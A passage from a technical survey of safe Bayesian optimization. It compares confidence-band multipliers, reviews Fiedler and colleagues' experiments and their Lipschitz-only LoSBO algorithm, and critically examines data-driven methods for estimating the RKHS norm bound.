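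The larger the norm bound, the later the Bayesian band becomes wider than the agnostic one. With 1,000 settings and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues exceeds 5 from the second round on, but it exceeds 10 only after about 180 million rounds. An agnostic user with a large norm bound will therefore have the wider band in any realistic experiment, but also the stronger guarantee.

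The constant multiplier also improves the regret. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) shows that the posterior standard deviations at the settings tried have a finite sum for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with $\nu > d$. The regret of GP-UCB is at most $2B$ times this sum, so it stays bounded however long the algorithm runs. The corresponding Bayesian bound grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$ because the multiplier does. Iwazaki calls this counterintuitive, since Bayesian regret is often smaller than worst-case regret when there is noise. It is an open question whether another Bayesian algorithm could keep its regret constant.

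### Noise that is not sub-Gaussian

Bounded noise also allows a guarantee that holds with certainty, though with a wider band. If no error exceeds $b$ in size, then $N_t$ is at most $b^2t$, and the multiplier $B + b\sqrt{t}/\sigma$ never fails. In the running example with $b = 1$, this multiplier is about 20, compared with at most 15.4 for a failure probability of 1%. The errors need not have mean zero, so the sensor may have a constant offset. But such an offset never averages out, so the band at a setting cannot become narrower than $b$ on either side, however often the algorithm measures there.

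Some noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution but still makes large errors exponentially rare. An example is Laplace noise, which some systems add to protect privacy. Vakili and colleagues extend their band for fixed settings to this case. For small $\delta$, the noise term then grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, so reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the noise term.

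*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* covers a much wider range, including network delays and radar errors, whose tails can be heavier still, and noise whose size depends on the setting. The user must be able to draw samples from the noise distribution. In each round, the algorithm draws a number of errors and takes the largest absolute value as its bound $\bar\varepsilon_t$ for that round's noise. The multiplier is

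$$B + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,\big(\bar\varepsilon_1^2+\dots+\bar\varepsilon_t^2\big)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{K}_t(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}$ and is always below 1. The method also takes the function's norm as known.

With confidence $1-\kappa$ over the simulated errors, the actual error in each round exceeds its bound with probability at most $\nu$. If $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are both 1% and there is a single unknown function, the algorithm needs 508 samples in the first round and about 1,425 in round 100.

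The second probability applies to each round separately. Over 100 rounds with $\nu = 1\%$, the chance that at least one error exceeds its bound can be as high as 63%. The band may still hold, because it depends only on the sum of the squared errors, but with heavy tails a single huge error can exceed the limit on the whole sum. A user who wants a 1% limit for the entire run would have to divide $\nu$ among the rounds as well, which requires many more samples in later rounds.

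If the noise is in fact normal with standard deviation 1, the multiplier in the running example is about 44, nearly three times that of the sub-Gaussian band. The gap widens over time because the method adds up worst cases without allowing for errors that cancel. Even after thousands of readings at one setting, the band there would extend more than three noise standard deviations on either side.

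## Ten thousand runs with a wrong multiplier, and a guarantee from slope alone

Engineers have been able to compute a reasonably narrow agnostic multiplier since 2012, but people running safe algorithms on robots usually pick a round number instead. Fiedler and colleagues found a multiplier of 2 in papers by Felix Berkenkamp and Matteo Turchetta, 3 in papers by Mohamed Helwa and Dominik Baumann, and 4 in a paper by Bhavya Sukhija, each written with colleagues. They know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid multiplier. In their 2024 paper, they test how much harm picking a multiplier this way can do, then propose an algorithm that relies on a limit on the slope of $f$ for safety and needs no multiplier.

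### What a constant multiplier means

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant multiplier roughly limits the failure probability of each trial, rather than of the whole run. This is right under the prior. If the lower edge at a setting just reaches the threshold, the setting is unsafe with probability 2.3% for a multiplier of 2, 0.13% for 3 and 0.003% for 4. Adding these up over 30 trials gives limits of 68%, 4% and 0.1% on the failure probability of the whole run. Someone who trusts the prior and plans only 30 trials can therefore justify a multiplier of 4, but hardly one of 2.

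The constants have no such meaning for a fixed function. A valid agnostic multiplier is at least as large as the norm bound, so a multiplier of 2 could cover only functions with a norm of at most 2.

It is also hard to judge a constant without looking at the rest of the model. If the user doubles the standard deviations of both the prior and the noise, the posterior mean stays the same and the posterior standard deviation doubles. A multiplier of 2 then gives the same band as a multiplier of 4 did before.

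### Thirty flights with a multiplier of 2

The first safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot relied on such a cautious model. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the two gains of a drone's position controller. In each trial the drone had 5 seconds to move 1 metre, and its score combined position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The algorithm chose among 10,000 pairs of gains, some of which would have crashed the drone. It started from a stable but poor controller, and the threshold was meant to rule out any controller much worse than that one.

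With a multiplier of 2 and no slope limit, the algorithm ran 30 trials without going below the threshold and found a controller that responded quickly and smoothly. Unrestricted GP-UCB would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

The kernel explains much of this success. Each gain had a range of 0.7, but the lengthscale was only 0.05. With the Matérn kernel in this experiment ($\nu = 3/2$), even an exact reading at one pair of gains has little effect at a distance of 0.05, where the band narrows only from 2 to 1.75 prior standard deviations on either side. The algorithm could therefore certify only gains close to those it had already tried. The score resembled a quadratic function of the gains, which is much smoother than the kernel assumed.

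Berkenkamp and colleagues chose these values deliberately. They argue that an unknown function may be hard to describe exactly, but that a user can usually err towards short lengthscales and large variances, though this requires more trials. In their later paper, they used the same lengthscale for a second controller and found the model conservative for the real drone.

The flights show that this combination of kernel and multiplier worked on this drone. They cannot support a figure such as 99%, because one run without a violation is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

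### How often the band misses the function

Fiedler and colleagues replaced the drone with artificial functions, which they could test thousands of times. They used a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14 to build 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10. For every function they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 100 randomly placed readings and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The regression used the correct kernel and noise variance. They checked on a fine grid whether a band with multiplier 2 contained the function.

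On average, the band missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This average alone proves little about the agnostic guarantee, because a multiplier of 2 is too small even for functions drawn from the prior.

The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. These two numbers imply that a failure picked at random comes from a function that fails, on average, in 83% of its data sets. The failures therefore come mostly from functions that the band misses nearly every time, like patient 100 in the example with one hundred functions.

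The main cause is the estimate's systematic error, which can be as large as ten posterior standard deviations for a function of norm 10. Adaptive choice cannot be a cause, because the algorithm did not choose any settings in this test.

### From a missed band to an unsafe trial

A band that misses the function does not always cause harm, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt. They again used 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs on each. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's mean value, so part of the interval was unsafe.

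One version of SafeOpt used a constant multiplier of 2. The others used the valid formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis with $\delta = 1\%$, but different values for the norm. Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this formula Real-β-SafeOpt. In the table, a run is unsafe if at least one trial fell below the threshold. Final performance is the function's value at the recommended setting, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

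| Multiplier | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| formula with norm 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| formula with norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| formula with norm 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The row for norm 2.5 shows the difference between the two kinds of guarantee more clearly than any other result in the paper. Averaged over the 100 functions, 0.859% of runs were unsafe, which is within the promised 1%, so the algorithm would have passed a test that pooled all the functions. But on the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, more than 13 times the limit. The way the researchers generated their functions acts as a prior here, and averaging over it hides the failure on that function.

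Fiedler and colleagues chose the worst function because of its violations. Selecting a result this way would normally be questionable, but it is appropriate for testing an agnostic guarantee. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the number of violations, since a true failure rate of 1% would make about 100 of 10,000 runs unsafe, give or take 10.

With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe. The theorem allows up to 1% of runs to be unsafe on every function, so the valid band is much wider than these functions require. Because the band is so wide, the algorithm never got started in 30% of runs, which count as safe, and final performance was six percentage points lower than with a multiplier of 2.

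A user who does not know the norm has little room for error in either direction. An estimate four times too small made the algorithm unsafe, while an estimate twice too large kept it from starting in more than two thirds of runs. The user also cannot tune the multiplier until the violations stop, because the tuning trials would themselves be unsafe. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues regard SafeOpt with a hand-set multiplier as cautious optimization, which may be useful but does not meet the original requirement that every trial be safe.

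### A lengthscale four times too long

A correct norm bound does not help if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn kernel and gave Real-β-SafeOpt a kernel with four times the true lengthscale. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because each function had the same number of runs, so the overall rate cannot exceed the rate on the worst function. Both figures appear in the preprint and in the published paper. If either is correct, at least one function had a failure rate of 9.43% or more, while the guaranteed limit was 1%.

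An error in the lengthscale acts like an error in the norm bound. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ in one dimension, making the lengthscale four times longer can multiply a function's norm by up to 8, because fine detail then adds more to the norm. A function of norm 10 may have a norm close to 80 under the longer kernel, while the algorithm still uses a bound of 10. With the squared-exponential kernel, the norm can even become infinite. This happens for a single kernel function $k(\cdot,c)$ with the true lengthscale if the assumed lengthscale is at least $\sqrt2$ times the true one.

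A lengthscale five times too short lowered performance. In another test, the functions came from a Matérn kernel but the algorithm used a squared-exponential kernel with the same lengthscale. Performance hardly changed, even though such functions lie outside the squared-exponential RKHS and the theorem does not cover them on a continuous domain. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the right lengthscale mattered more in these tests than the right type of kernel.

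### A safety proof without a norm

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). For safety it requires a safe seed set, a slope limit $L$ and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise. After each trial, LoSBO adds to its safe set every setting that the latest reading certifies:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \big\{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h\big\}.$$

The proof is again an induction over rounds. The seeds are safe by assumption. Suppose that all settings in $S_{t-1}$ are safe and that $x$ is new in $S_t$. The reading $y_{t-1}$ exceeds the true value $f(x_{t-1})$ by at most $E$, so

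$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \;\ge\; y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \;\ge\; h.$$

The first inequality follows from the slope limit, the second from the noise bound, and the third from the condition for joining the safe set, so $x$ is safe.

This guarantee is deterministic. It holds for every function within the slope limit and every sequence of errors within the noise bound, even if an adversary picks each error after seeing the algorithm's choice.

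LoSBO still uses a GP to decide where to measure, with the same maximizers and expanders as SafeOpt. A wrong kernel or multiplier can waste trials without making any of them unsafe. The user can therefore refit the lengthscale or change the multiplier during a run. Doing so in SafeOpt would undermine its guarantee.

In the stimulator example, the readings are 1.0 at 1 mA and 0.8 at 2 mA, the slope limit is 1.1 per mA, and no error exceeds 0.1. LoSBO certifies 1.5 mA, because $1.0 - 0.1 - 0.55 = 0.35$, and 2.5 mA, because $0.8 - 0.1 - 0.55 = 0.15$. Real-β-SafeOpt with a norm bound of 1.1 and $\delta = 1\%$ has a multiplier of 5.3. Its lower edges, 0.46 at 1 mA and 0.27 at 2 mA, are both below the 0.55 needed to move half a milliampere, so it has to keep measuring at its seeds.

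Agnostic bands are so wide because they involve a weighted sum of errors whose weights depend on earlier noise. LoSBO also avoids this difficulty, since each certificate uses a single reading. The proof therefore extends easily to normal noise, which has no upper limit. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the user sets $E = 3.72\,\sigma$, the probability that any of 100 readings is too high by more than $E$ is at most 1%. LoSBO is then safe throughout those 100 trials with probability at least 99%, for every function within the slope limit. This is an ordinary agnostic guarantee, but it requires neither a norm bound nor the information gain.

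Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof allows even weaker assumptions. The noise bound may vary with the setting and over time, and any known, increasing function of distance can replace $L\,d(x,x')$.

### How well it explores

In the comparison above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, the highest of all versions. It also outperformed Real-β-SafeOpt in further tests with 20 trials per run, even when Real-β-SafeOpt received the correct kernel, norm, slope and noise level. This is probably because LoSBO can search with an overconfident multiplier of 2 without risking safety.

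LoSBO had no unsafe runs, but this adds nothing to the proof, because its slope limit was practically certain to be valid. The researchers computed the steepest slope of each true function on a fine grid and multiplied it by 1.1, which no user can do with an unknown function. The researchers gave Real-β-SafeOpt wrong norms and both algorithms wrong kernels, but never gave LoSBO a wrong slope limit. A test comparable to the one with norm 2.5 would set LoSBO's limit to a quarter of the true slope.

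The performance figures also depend on this limit being accurate. A user who sets $L$ three times too high as a precaution can move only a third as far from each reading.

SafeOpt's exploration theorem does not apply to LoSBO, because the theorem's proof needs the same band to determine both which settings are safe and which could enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some pathological cases, but they saw no such cases in their experiments.

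Their choice of $E$ makes such a case easy to construct. If no error exceeds $b$, then $E = b$ is enough for safety, but they set $E = 2b$ to prevent false alarms. A safe setting just above the threshold can produce a reading below it, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. With $E = 2b$, every newly certified setting lies at least $b$ above the threshold, so its readings cannot fall below it.

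Suppose an exact reading at some setting would certify a neighbour with $0.5\,b$ to spare. The highest possible reading there is $b$ above the true value, and LoSBO subtracts $2b$, so its bound always falls short of certifying the neighbour by at least $0.5\,b$. The setting remains an expander as long as the band contains $f$, but sampling it never expands the safe set. SafeOpt would eventually certify the neighbour, because its estimate averages out the noise.

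With $E = b$, repeated readings help. LoSBO never withdraws a certificate, so only the highest reading at a setting matters, and subtracting $b$ from it gives a lower bound on the true value. If the noise is uniform between $-b$ and $b$, the average gap between this bound and the true value shrinks like $1/n$ after $n$ readings, while the error of an average shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

LoSBO also inherits SafeOpt's need for a grid to find the expanders, and grids become impractical beyond about three dimensions. But each reading $y$ certifies a ball of radius $(y - E - h)/L$ around its setting as safe. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches these balls for the highest upper edge, using standard gradient methods instead of a grid. In one dimension it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on benchmark functions with two, six and ten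 dimensions, but there they compared it only with random search.

### Is a slope easier to know than a norm?

For smooth kernels, a user who knows a norm bound $B$ also has a valid slope limit, such as $B/\ell$ for the squared-exponential kernel. LoSBO requires no other knowledge of the function. A slope limit does not imply a norm bound, because a function with a gentle slope can have an infinite norm.

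The practical argument for a slope limit is that engineers can relate it to things they already know. The limit might come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and a value such as 1.1 comfort points per milliampere has units that a clinician can discuss. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a norm bound from what they know about a system. They conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a bound.

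Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped the slope limit for nearly the opposite reason. They found a kernel more intuitive to specify than a slope, and warned that a wrong slope limit leads to either excessive caution or unsafe trials. But the two groups compare the slope limit with different things. Choosing a kernel may well be easier than choosing a slope limit, but an agnostic guarantee also requires a norm bound, which Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided choosing by setting the multiplier by hand.

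A slope limit can still be hard to find, because it has to hold where the function is steepest. In control, this is often at the edge of stability. Consider a system whose deviation from its target starts at 1 and is multiplied by $a$ in every step, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Its squared deviations add up to $1/(1-a^2)$. Suppose this sum must not exceed 10. At $a = 0.5$, the sum is 1.33 and rises at a rate of about 1.8 per unit of $a$. At the safety limit, near $a = 0.95$, it rises at about 190 per unit.

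An engineer who estimates the slope around $a = 0.5$ would get a limit a hundred times too small, and LoSBO could then go straight to an unstable system with $a > 1$. With the correct limit of 190, LoSBO's first step from 0.5 would be at most 0.046. A norm bound has the same problem, because a steep function also has a large norm. Trials on the real system can't reliably supply the slope either, because they would already have to be safe, as Fiedler and colleagues stress. A simulation helps only if it is accurate near the edge of stability, where models are often least accurate.

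In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) report the first real-world test of the approach, on a self-driving car. They extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own slope limit and noise bound, and tuned the controller that steers the car along a planned path. Each trial was one lap of a test track. They suggest estimating the slope limits from simulation data or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the outcome changes with the parameters.

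The safe-set formula in Menn and colleagues' paper needs a correction before anyone implements it. As printed, it applies the latest reading to every setting already in the safe set, but the proof covers only the setting that produced the reading. After a good lap with one controller, the formula would therefore certify the neighbours of a much worse controller as safe.

In simulation, the algorithm performed about as well as the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt. On the test vehicle, it improved the initial controller, and the vehicle never left the track or violated any other constraint. An earlier project that used safe Bayesian optimization to tune a single parameter on a race car reported some safety violations.

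## Estimating the norm bound from data

LoSBO removes the norm bound from the safety proof. Other researchers keep the bound and try to estimate it from the readings. This cannot work without a further assumption, because readings give only a lower bound on the norm. The methods proposed so far either bring back a prior or need measurements that a safe algorithm cannot make.

### Readings give only a lower bound

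Suppose the stimulator's two readings, 1.0 at 1 mA and 0.8 at 2 mA, are exact. The smallest-norm function through these points has norm 1.03 and equals 0.99 at 1.5 mA. Subtracting from it a function that is zero at 1 and 2 mA and positive in between keeps the readings the same but increases the norm. If comfort at 1.5 mA falls to −1, the norm is at least 11.4, and if it falls to −10, the norm is at least 63.

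The same is true of any finite data set. Every function that fits exact readings is a sum $f = s + g$, where $s$ is the smallest-norm function through the data and $g$ is zero at every measured setting. The two parts are orthogonal in the RKHS, so

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s\|_k^2 + \|g\|_k^2.$$

The data determine $s$ but give no information about $g$, which can be arbitrarily negative at untried settings. Any upper bound computed from the data alone is therefore wrong for some function that fits the data perfectly.

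Allowing the estimate to fail in 1% of runs does not help. With a Matérn kernel, the RKHS contains dips that are zero outside a very small region. If an algorithm makes 30 trials and there are 3,000 such dips that do not overlap, each trial can land in at most one dip, so at least one dip has at least a 99% chance of being missed throughout the run. Adding that dip to the function, however deep it is, does not change the readings in the runs that miss it. If the dip is deep enough, the estimated bound is too small in about 99% of runs.

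The norm of $s$ is still useful as a lower bound, and new exact readings can only raise it. In an example from *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), about 40 random samples gave almost the whole norm, and samples at the peaks and valleys alone gave over 90% of it. But when the function is unknown, the user cannot tell how much of the norm is missing. The paper recommends multiplying the lower bound by a safety factor based on expert knowledge, which "hopefully" turns it into an upper bound.

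The impossibility argument relies on a function that is zero at all the data but not everywhere. In a linear model with finitely many features, no such function exists once the data's feature vectors span the feature space. *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that starts from an assumed norm bound and refines it with data. The algorithm's regret bound eventually stops depending on the initial assumption. But the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels have infinitely many features, so on a continuous domain the function can always have a dip that the data don't reveal.

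### Guessing and doubling

Guessing a norm bound and repeatedly doubling it is enough for low regret. *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017) describes this trick for rewards of unknown range. The algorithm doubles its guess and restarts each time it sees a reward outside the guessed range. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) uses guesses for the RKHS norm that grow by a factor of $e$, and proves a regret bound.

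In safe learning, the reading that shows the guess was too low may come from the harmful trial itself. Suppose the clinician guesses a norm bound of 1.1 and again has exact readings of 1.0 and 0.8. The estimate at 2.5 mA is 0.53 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.39, so the lower edge of the band is $0.53 - 1.1 \times 0.39 \approx 0.11$. This is above the threshold of 0, so the algorithm tries 2.5 mA. If the patient's true comfort there is −0.5, the reading proves that the norm is at least 2.85. The algorithm then doubles its guess twice, to 4.4, but only after the trial has hurt the patient.

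The first two readings were consistent with the guess of 1.1. The clinician would have learned nothing new from more measurements at 1 and 2 mA.

### A class that grows over time

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, go further and treat both the norm and the lengthscales as unknown. Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, runs GP-UCB with a class of functions that grows from round to round:

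$$\ell_t = \frac{\ell_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0.$$

Here $\ell_0$ and $B_0$ are initial guesses, $d$ is the dimension, and $g$ and $b$ are increasing functions. A shorter lengthscale admits rougher functions, but it can also raise the norm of functions already in the class. The factor $g(t)^d$ more than offsets this increase, so once the class contains the true function, it always will.

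Let $t_0$ be a round by which both $g$ and $b$ have grown enough for the class to contain $f$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret satisfies

$$R_T \le 2B\,t_0 + \sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,I_T},$$

where $B$ is the true norm bound and $I_T$ is the information from the settings tried. Before $t_0$ the band may miss the function, but each of these rounds costs at most $2B$. Their total cost is a constant, which becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. The class must grow slowly enough to keep the second term sublinear.

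That first phase can be long. Berkenkamp and colleagues give $b(t) = g(t) = \log t$ as an example of suitable growth. If the true norm is ten times the initial guess, then by the formula the band may take about 22,000 rounds to become reliable. They also propose faster schedules that respond to the data, but under any schedule the user cannot tell when the first phase has ended. A safe algorithm would have no guarantee during this phase, and Berkenkamp and colleagues do not claim one.

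The way A-GP-UCB recovers from a bad guess is also unsuitable for safe learning. If a function is almost straight except for one narrow bump, readings from the straight part may favour a lengthscale far too long. In the A-GP-UCB paper's example, a prior favouring short lengthscales did not prevent this error. A-GP-UCB corrects it by exploring until the trials cover the whole domain, including the settings that a safe algorithm has to avoid.

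### PACSBO and its random functions

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), short for "probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization", estimates the norm before each trial and passes the estimate to SafeOpt. The algorithm first predicts the norm with a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms. The network's inputs are the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the trials cover the domain.

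A prediction alone carries no guarantee, so PACSBO compares it with the norms of thousands of random functions that could have produced the same readings. Each has the form

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \alpha_s\,k(x, x_s).$$

After $t$ trials, the first $t$ centres $x_s$ are the measured settings, and their coefficients make $\rho$ match the readings up to noise. The algorithm draws the other centres uniformly from the domain and their coefficients uniformly between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$. The norm of each finite sum follows from the formula in the first section.

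The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions. With $q$ draws, it requires

$$B \ge \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q \|\rho_j\|_k + W\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $W$ is the difference between the largest and smallest norm that a random function can have. Then $B$ is at least the true norm with probability $1-\delta$. PACSBO raises the network's prediction until it meets this condition.

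The probability $1-\delta$ covers only the error from averaging $q$ draws rather than infinitely many, which more draws can make as small as desired. It does not cover the possibility that the true function has a larger norm than the average, which the assumption rules out.

A short calculation shows how much the user decides by choosing $n$ and $\bar\alpha$. If the readings are exact, the average squared norm of the random functions is

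$$\|s\|_k^2 + \frac{(n-t)\,\bar\alpha^2}{3}\,v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the posterior variance for exact readings, averaged over the domain. The first term is the lower bound from the data. The second is an allowance for what the data have not shown, and the user sets its size. With the paper's usual choice of $n = 100$ and $\bar\alpha = 1$, the typical norm before any reading is about 5.8. With $\bar\alpha = 0.04$ it is 0.23. The user has replaced a guess at $B$ with a guess at $n$ and $\bar\alpha$, although the new guess matters less as readings fill the domain.

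In three examples with a true norm of 1, the required bound fell from 5.71 with 5 readings to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. These readings came from all over the domain. But a safe algorithm leaves large parts of it unexplored, so the average variance $v_t$ stays high.

PACSBO therefore also uses local norms. It fits separate models to the region spanned by the trials so far, to that region enlarged by 10%, and to the whole domain. Restricting a function to a smaller region cannot increase its norm, and a reward is often roughest in the unsafe region, which the algorithm should not visit.

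In one test, the researchers deliberately set $\bar\alpha = 0.04$ for a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 made an unsafe trial, while PACSBO stayed safe. PACSBO's neural network kept it safe, since such a small $\bar\alpha$ makes the check against random functions almost meaningless, as they acknowledge. PACSBO also tuned a controller that balances a real pendulum, with no failure in 15 samples. The paper proves a result about the norm estimate but not about the safety of the whole algorithm.

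### A safety theorem with an estimated norm

The 2025 successor by Tokmak and colleagues supplies a safety theorem. Instead of averaging the norms of the random functions, it sorts them, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains as $B_t$. With $m$ functions, the algorithm may discard $r$ of them if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{m}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{m-i} \le \kappa.$$

This rule comes from the scenario approach. If the true norm is another draw from the same distribution as the random norms, then with confidence $1-\kappa$ over the computer's draws, it exceeds $B_t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. The experiments used $m = 1000$, $\gamma = 10\%$ and $\kappa = 1\%$, which lets the algorithm discard about 78 functions. A neural network can raise the bound further but is not part of the proof.

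The rest resembles SafeOpt with the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. The norm bound also gives the slope limit. Under the safety theorem, with confidence $1-\kappa$, every trial is safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. For the values in the experiments, this lower bound is $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%.

The proof has a gap in the step from one round to all rounds. Each round uses the smallest estimate so far, so one estimate that is too low makes the bound too low in every later round. The proof limits the probability that an estimate is too low to $\gamma$ for a round fixed in advance, but then applies this limit to whichever round fails first. If the estimates in 30 rounds each had an independent 10% chance of being too low, the smallest would be too low with probability 96%. The real estimates are far from independent, so the true probability may be much lower,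 but the proof does not show that it is at most 10%. A union bound over a planned number of rounds would fix this step. For 30 rounds, it would require a few thousand random functions per round.

Local norms raise the same issue. The algorithm places several cubes of increasing size around every trial and estimates a norm for each cube. After 30 trials with three cubes each, it has 91 regions to choose from, including the whole domain. It then tries the most uncertain candidate across all of them, but the guarantee covers one region at a time.

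### How much of a prior comes back

The theorem depends on the paper's Assumption 2. In every round, given the readings so far, the norms of the random functions and the norm of the true function must be independent draws from the same distribution. This makes no sense in the agnostic setting, where the true norm is a fixed number. The assumption requires supposing that the true function was also drawn at random, and that the algorithm generates its functions in the same way.

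Tokmak and colleagues describe the common distribution as "potentially unknown", but the algorithm has to sample from it, so the user must in effect specify it. They acknowledge that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting", but argue that a norm bound also imposes prior knowledge and that their method at least lets the data correct it. That is true, but a correct norm bound gives SafeOpt an agnostic guarantee, while Assumption 2 gives only a guarantee averaged over functions.

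The assumption is also hard to satisfy literally. An appendix gives a sufficient condition, which is that the true function is a sum of the same form as the random ones, with its first $t$ centres at the settings the algorithm has tried. But the function is fixed before the algorithm chooses those settings, so its centres could match them only by coincidence.

Still, the method needs less than a full GP prior. The proof uses the assumption only to compare norms, so the random functions need not otherwise resemble the true one. For a particular function, the rest of the proof is agnostic if the estimated norm is large enough in every round. The sampling methods for safe control described earlier are stricter because they start from a known norm bound and need at least one draw close to the true function.

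In its discussion of regret, *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) notes that Bayesian algorithms do not need to know the norm but usually need to know the prior, which it describes as a stronger assumption. A user of the 2025 algorithm has to assume a distribution of norms, but still gets the wide agnostic band rather than the narrower one that a full GP prior would justify.

### What the experiments tested

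To test the norm estimate, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms spread evenly between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for only two of them, well within the 10% that the theorem allows. But the random functions used for the estimate have 500 terms and $\bar\alpha = 1$, so before any reading their typical norm is already about 13, larger than that of any test function. A harder test would use functions of norm 30 that look smooth wherever the algorithm measures. The count also pools all 200 functions, so it tests the average failure rate across them, as in SafeOpt's original experiment.

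In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. SafeOpt failed to find it in the available trials with a norm bound of 25, and made unsafe trials with a bound of 1. Further experiments used policies trained for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and a four-legged "ant". The simulations were changed after training, for instance by adding wind, and each algorithm had to improve the policy by learning a constant correction with one to eight components.

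The new algorithm improved the reward on all six machines without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated the safety limit, in some cases by crashing the lander. With a large bound, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. These comparisons show how a badly guessed bound harms SafeOpt's performance. In the one-dimensional example, the true norm was known, but SafeOpt was never run with that value. Much of the improvement over SafeOpt with six and eight components also comes from the local cubes, which allow a finer grid.

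On a real pendulum, the new algorithm made 30 trials without a failure and clearly improved the controller.

### Extrapolating from ever finer grids

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) avoids a prior by assuming extra smoothness. The user measures the function without noise on finer and finer grids. As the grid gets finer, the norm of the smallest-norm function $s$ through the data rises towards the true norm. If the user knew how fast the gap between the two norms closes, they could extrapolate the true norm from a few grids.

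For a function that is merely in the RKHS, the gap can close arbitrarily slowly. The method therefore assumes that $f$ is smoother than the RKHS requires. Let $c_i = \int f\,\psi_i$ be the function's coefficients, with the eigenfunctions $\psi_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ introduced earlier. The assumption is that

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i^{\vartheta}} < \infty \quad\text{for some } \vartheta > 1.$$

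With $\vartheta = 1$, this would be the ordinary condition for belonging to the RKHS. Let $w$ be the largest distance from any setting to the nearest grid point, and let $\tau$ be the kernel's order of smoothness. For suitably even grids and $\vartheta \le 2$, Wenzel and colleagues prove that

$$\|f - s\|_k \le C\,w^{(\vartheta'-1)\tau} \quad\text{for every } \vartheta' < \vartheta.$$

They also prove the converse, so one can infer how smooth the function is from the observed rate. Approximation theorists call this faster convergence "superconvergence". The user only needs to know that some $\vartheta > 1$ works, not its value.

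The first of their two algorithms fits a curve $c - c'w^{\beta}$ to the squared norms of $s$ on the successive grids and takes $\sqrt{c}$ as the estimate. The second fits a power law to the changes from one grid to the next and sums the changes it predicts for later grids, which should give an upper bound. For the function $(x^2-1)^2$ and one Matérn kernel, the true norm is 7.301, the first estimate is 7.309 and the second is 7.314.

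The paper says that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound when the true norm was known. Its table has one exception among 16 cases. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the roughest kernel, the estimate is 4.49873, just below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the output is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. The paper calls the algorithms "to some extent heuristic", since the theorems describe ever finer grids and a user has finitely many points.

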